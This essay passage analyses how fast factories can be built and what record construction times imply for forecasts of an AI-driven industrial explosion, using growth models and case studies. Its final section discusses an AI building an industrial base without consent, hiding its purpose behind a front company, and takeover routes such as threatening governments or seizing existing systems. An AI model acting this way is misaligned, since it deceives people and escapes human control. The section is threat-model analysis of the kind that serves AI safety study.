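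However, China's speed does not extend to chip factories, which by VerWey's count took nearly two years to build there in the 2010s. China's building industry grew up around a large and fairly steady flow of projects, so if the number of new factories suddenly tripled, even Chinese builders would probably have to wait for equipment. A network of suppliers is also harder for a Western country to copy than a construction method.

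### What one builder uses up

Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a recipe. The conditions behind the fast builds include both rival and non-rival ones, along with some that become less scarce over time.

| Condition | If many builders want it at once | How the supply grows |
|---|---|---|
| A place at the front of a queue | Loses its value | Only when the supplier makes more |
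| Spare power or an empty building | The first builders take it | New power stations, lines and buildings |
| A proven design | Everyone can use it | No need |
| Quicker approval rules | Everyone can use them, if agencies have enough staff | More reviewers |
| Space on local roads | Traffic slows every site | New roads, or sites farther apart |
| Experienced crews | Only some sites get them | Training on each new project |

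TSMC said it delayed its second factory in Kumamoto because of traffic from the first. A government can avoid much of that problem by spreading sites out, but builders then lose some of the advantages of a cluster.

Experienced crews matter most over several years, because they can multiply. Suppose a country starts with one crew that can build a factory in a year. After each project, every crew splits in two, and each half hires enough newcomers to return to full size. The country would have 16 crews after four years and 128 after seven.

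This assumption is optimistic, but shipyards on the Gulf coast expanded faster. Their workforce grew 33-fold between January 1940 and December 1943, doubling about every nine months, and Thompson's research suggests that shipbuilders lost little knowledge as workers came and went. However, 128 crews would still need 128 times as many transformers as one crew.

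## What the records imply for construction directed by AI

Robot crews could multiply faster than human ones, because a new robot can run a trained robot's software from its first day. But the factories they build would need just as many electrical transformers. Anyone who forecasts an AI-driven industrial boom therefore has to assume how long a factory takes to build, and several forecasters have based that assumption on record-speed builds.

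### Factories in weeks

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply by asking how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night and matched a very productive person would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. An owner who spent all the earnings on more robots could double the fleet in about five months.

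They reject this figure, partly because of construction. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new ones within weeks, which they call a 50-fold speedup. They expect that building this fast would be very expensive, and probably impossible without much better technology. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year, and consider construction a small problem at that pace because people have built ambitious factories in under a year.

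The records support the longer doubling time far better than the shorter one. Tesla took ten months in Shanghai, which is only 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as one to two years. The ten weeks at S-50 covered only about a third of the plant.

### The cost of waiting

Binder uses a simple model to show how construction delays slow growth. Imagine an economy that makes only one kind of good, capital, and reinvests all of it. With no delay, its capital grows at a rate *k*. Now suppose that new capital starts working only *L* years after the economy produces it. The capital that comes into use today dates from *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*), so

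*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*).

The table shows the solutions to this equation for *k* = 0.8 and *k* = 1.6 per year. The lower value is close to the rate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for a fully automated economy that runs its plants around the clock.

| Lag | Growth rate, *k* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *k* = 0.8 (years) | Doubling time, *k* = 1.6 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
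| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Doubling *k* halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but cuts it by only 30% if the lag is two years. An economy therefore loses more by waiting for new factories as its factories become more productive.

Binder puts the average lag at about half the build time, because a builder commits materials gradually. The first steel is committed at the start of construction, and the last machine is installed shortly before the facility opens. A two-year build therefore has an average lag of one year, and a six-month build has a lag of three months. Building four times as fast would shorten the doubling time from 1.4 years to 1.0, which is useful but much less than a fourfold gain.

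If spending is spread evenly over construction, capital waits on average for half the build time. Once the plant is complete, all of its capital waits through any delay, such as a month spent idle while engineers look for a fault. A six-month build followed by six idle months therefore has an average lag of nine months, the same as an 18-month build that works at once. Records that measure only the time to first operation leave out these later delays, which slow growth more per month than construction does.

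The equation also shows that Davidson and Hadshar's five-month doubling would not strictly require building factories in weeks. A ten-month build means a lag of five months, during which the economy doubles once, so its capital must be twice as productive as it would need to be with instant construction. The required *k* is about 3.3 a year, four times the value in the table's second column. Even with instant construction, it would be about 1.7, still about twice the table's value. With today's production methods, robots therefore could not sustain a five-month doubling, however fast factories were built.

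In Binder's full model, which covers nearly 400 industries, the lag has a milder effect because vehicles and machinery arrive sooner than buildings. If equipment takes about five weeks to come into use, raising the lag for structures from three months to two years lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.4 years.

His main estimate assumes a six-month lag for structures, which corresponds to a build time of about a year. That is close to the build time Denain and Rivière call usual in China, so the estimate does not depend on any record build.

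Delays slow growth more at the start of an expansion. Binder also simulated the transition from today's economy. If new plants worked as soon as someone paid for them, energy production would double in 2.4 years. With an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, doubling would take about four years. The added time is several times the lag, probably because the lags occur in sequence, since the economy has to make machine tools before it can make the equipment for new power stations.

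### Record times as normal times

Binder also considers a faster scenario, in which AI has redesigned production around cheap robot labor and output doubles every four to eight months. For this scenario, he assumes that construction matches the fastest demonstrated times, permits take no time, and manufacturers start on equipment orders immediately.

Treating the fastest times as normal is reasonable if they were rare only because skill and attention are rare. Capable AI could give every site the planning that Tesla's Shanghai factory got, but it could not ensure that every site already had a substation.

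*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build a large factory in three to six months, which looks optimistic. The crews in Shanghai already worked around the clock and took ten months, so any saving would have to come from faster machines, more prefabrication or fewer mistakes. Of the record builds, only S-50 and Colossus started operating within six months, and Colossus began with a finished building. The fastest Chinese factories, which took six to nine months, are better support for the upper end of Binder's range, but nothing comparable supports the lower end.

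Removing permits would save a much larger share of the lead time on an American project that needs a full federal review than it would have at Tesla's Shanghai factory.

Governments might keep their permit requirements, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a single country waived them and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. A country that started with 2% of world industry and doubled it every year, while everyone else grew by 3% a year, would have half of the total after about six years. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 12.

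The competition argument is strongest for countries that already have a large industrial base. China's builders, for example, are fast largely because their suppliers are nearby. A small country would have to import nearly all of its first machines, and rivals who feared being overtaken could refuse to sell them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that authoritarian countries could have an advantage, since their governments may be readier to ignore environmental rules and to reinvest more of their output.

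Leaving out queues makes sense for an economy that has been growing fast for some time, because its suppliers have grown along with their customers. Binder, commenting online as djbinder, argues that an economy can compensate for an industry's long lead times by expanding its production. If output doubles every year and a machine takes a year to make, the supplier must start two machines today for each one it delivers today. That ties up more capital, but it need not stop growth if the machines are a small part of the total.

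In the first years, though, the extra capacity does not exist. A model that counts only the time needed to make a transformer does not apply until someone has built many more transformer factories.

### Concrete, heat and trial runs

Binder's faster scenario still includes the delays from physical processes such as curing concrete and furnace linings. Builders have to heat a new lining slowly because trapped water can turn to steam and crack it.

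Most of these waits last days or weeks, and they often overlap with other work. Precast concrete can harden in the supplier's yard while crews dig the foundations.

AI may shorten the time concrete takes to harden by changing the mix. *Concrete Role in AI Shells* (2026) reports that a mix refined from past performance data, with help from the University of Illinois and the building-materials company Amrize, reached full structural strength 43% faster than conventional mixes and cracked less. The builders used it for a data center in Minnesota. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, so the new mix would shorten the build by about 12 days at most, and only if crews were waiting for the concrete.

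Testing and ramp-up can take much longer, as they did at Y-12 and Tesla's Megafactory. For industries such as metals, refining and chips, Binder assumes that AI would cut the time between finishing a plant and running it properly to about a third of its current length. No record build achieved a cut near that size. The closest example is Kumamoto's lead over Arizona at this stage, but the Kumamoto fab was making an older kind of chip.

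AI might well achieve such a cut, for instance by finding faults in simulation before anyone switches the plant on. But that depends on how good AI will be at diagnosis, and fast construction in Shanghai or Memphis is hardly evidence of that.

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines the energy payback time of a power source as the time it takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by no more than about 10% a day, so doubling would take at least about a week. Only panels with a shorter payback time could lower that minimum, however fast crews could build.

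### One factory, step by step

The invented factory from the beginning, with its lead time of 28 months, shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose AI does all the planning and engineering, but people still do the physical work. AI cuts design and permits from five months to two, the legal minimum. Better sequencing cuts fit-out from four months to three. Better diagnosis cuts commissioning from two months to one and a half, and ramp-up from six months to three.

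Next, the supplier moves the owner to the front of its queue, so the machines arrive in month 4. Then robot crews cut the time needed to build the shell from eight months to three, and the time for fit-out to one and a half months. Finally, the government waives the permits and AI finishes the design almost immediately.

| Change, added to those above it | Machines arrive | Shell finished | Lead time (months) |
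|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 16 | Month 13 | 28 |
| AI planning and diagnosis | Month 16 | Month 10 | 23.5 |
| First place in the queue | Month 4 | Month 10 | 17.5 |
| Robot crews | Month 4 | Month 5 | 11 |
| No permits | Month 4 | Month 3 | 10 |

AI planning alone shortens the project by four and a half months, all of them after the machines arrive. It also cuts three months from design and permits, but this doesn't bring the finish any closer, because the building shell just stands empty for longer until the machines arrive. For the same reason, the last step saves one month instead of two.

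The time each step appears to save depends on the order in which the steps are taken. Moving to the front of the queue saves six months here, but would save only three if it were the only change. An estimate of "the effect of AI" on build times therefore means little without an assumption about supplies.

In the ten-month version, commissioning and ramp-up take four and a half months, nearly half of the total. If AI were no better than people at getting a new plant to work, these stages would take eight months and the lead time would be 13.5 months, still less than half of the original 28.

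### What AI has done on building sites so far

These scenarios would need much more measured evidence than exists. The concrete mix is a real result, but it concerns one material. The toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics have developed an autonomous machine that drills anchor holes in cured concrete, which is useful during fit-out. Neither result shows how much sooner a whole building would open.

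*The Blueprint for a Smarter Future*, a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, cites a 2025 MIT Sloan study in which 65% of construction leaders said their companies did not yet use AI or predictive analytics for planning or execution. Experts told the firm that new technology can take 15 to 20 years to catch on in construction. These figures give some indication of how quickly existing contractors would change, but little indication of what a new contractor run by AI could do.

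Physical work on site may be the harder part to automate. The headline of Athow and Hale's (2026) article on autonomous construction machines quotes the view that "Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments you could ask". A factory robot works in a place designed for it, whereas a building site changes every day and is full of people, mud and unfinished floors. Builders can avoid part of the problem by making large sections in a factory.

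DuPont's trial of the critical path method on maintenance shutdowns is a better measure of what planning can do, but it is almost 70 years old. A comparable test of AI would have it schedule a few dozen similar projects and compare their opening dates with those of projects scheduled by people. AI's effect on permit applications would be easier to test, because agencies record when they receive and decide each one.

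Claims about AI-managed workers rest on indirect evidence. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers could wear cameras and microphones and get continuous advice from AI. They estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double the manual workforce, bringing total physical output to roughly ten times today's level.

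The estimate is based on gaps between average and excellent workers and firms, so it assumes that advice can close most of those gaps. It is also an estimate of output, and a tenfold increase in output would not make a factory go up ten times as fast. Doubling a crew's productivity can halve the time for a task if labor is the limit, but it saves no time while the crew is waiting for a delivery, a test result or a signature.

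### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They criticize both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who name an obstacle and stop there. For example, slow clinical trials may limit how quickly AI can cure diseases, so the next step is to ask whether trials could become faster.

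*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that adoption will be especially slow where mistakes endanger people. Those places include power stations and chemical plants.

Record builds partly support this view, because much of the speed at Wilhelmshaven and in Shanghai came from officials changing their procedures. But those institutions changed within months once governments badly wanted the result. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an industrial boom would create the same urgency, and whether that urgency would last longer than it did for Germany's gas terminals.

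Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, AI would help more with schedules and drawings, which software can check for clashes, than with unfamiliar faults in a new plant, so ramp-up would be the slow stage.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He writes that no one knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few more years for adoption hardly matter compared with that uncertainty. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or railroads, because an employer can just give them a job. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that fast growth will ever happen, but a few years still matter a lot to a government that has to prepare.

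He has a similar answer to the objection that some tasks will still need people. If humans had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This argument works for the amount of labor but not for elapsed time. If the remaining human task is a two-week inspection on the critical path, 20 times as many inspectors can serve 20 times as many sites, but each site still waits two weeks.

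A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair description of what a maximum growth rate can establish. A record build likewise shows that a construction speed is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely other projects are to reach it.

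The engineering estimates that Epoch AI recommends could assume, for example, that AI can do any remote job and that each copy runs on a single high-end chip. Epoch AI rejects the objection that nobody can model superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might also find a way to build something that the expert-level AIs could not. When Epoch AI proposed this in July 2026, it could think of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's work on energy.

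For factories, such an estimate would need the task list of a recent project, with its queue times and test results. Companies have these records but rarely publish them.

### With permission and without it

A government-backed expansion can use nearly everything that made the record builds fast, but an AI that tries to build an industrial base without consent would lose most of those advantages.

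| Condition | With government support | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Priority with suppliers | Officials can order it for chosen projects | The AI has to outbid others, and suppliers can stop deliveries |
| Land and permits | Officials can take land and waive rules | The AI has to pass as an ordinary company or build illegally |
| Grid power | The utility can hurry | The utility can disconnect the site |
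| Workers | The government can help recruit and house them | People who learn the purpose can leave or report it |
| Designs and planning | Available | Available |

Hanford is the clearest example of the first column. A private group that the government opposed could not have obtained Hanford's land or its priority with suppliers, however skilled the group was at planning.

An AI building without consent could still conceal its purpose. It could act through a company, rent a building and tell its contractors they were fitting out a warehouse. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret while employing tens of thousands of people, although it had the government's help. The company could also copy xAI's approach of using an existing building and rented turbines. But it would wait in the same queues as other customers, and trying to jump them would attract attention.

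Hiding the building itself would be harder, since analysts could count the chillers and turbines at xAI's sites from above. But being noticed might not stop a project. xAI kept turbines running through long disputes over their permits. The authorities would presumably act faster against an AI they knew to be hostile, if only by cutting off its power, but they might not know it was hostile.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Record builds are weaker evidence for a rapid takeover because they show how fast people can build a factory with wide cooperation, which is in under a year. An AI without that cooperation would probably need longer, unless it already controlled enough robots and suppliers to build without human help. The delay would give people more time to notice and respond.

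Some routes to takeover need no construction. An AI could try to persuade or threaten a government, or seize control of systems that already exist. It could also wait for governments to build an automated economy and let AI run it. Binder expects such an economy to need no workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. The AI would then have the land, power and factories, and the speed of construction would only have determined how soon it got them.
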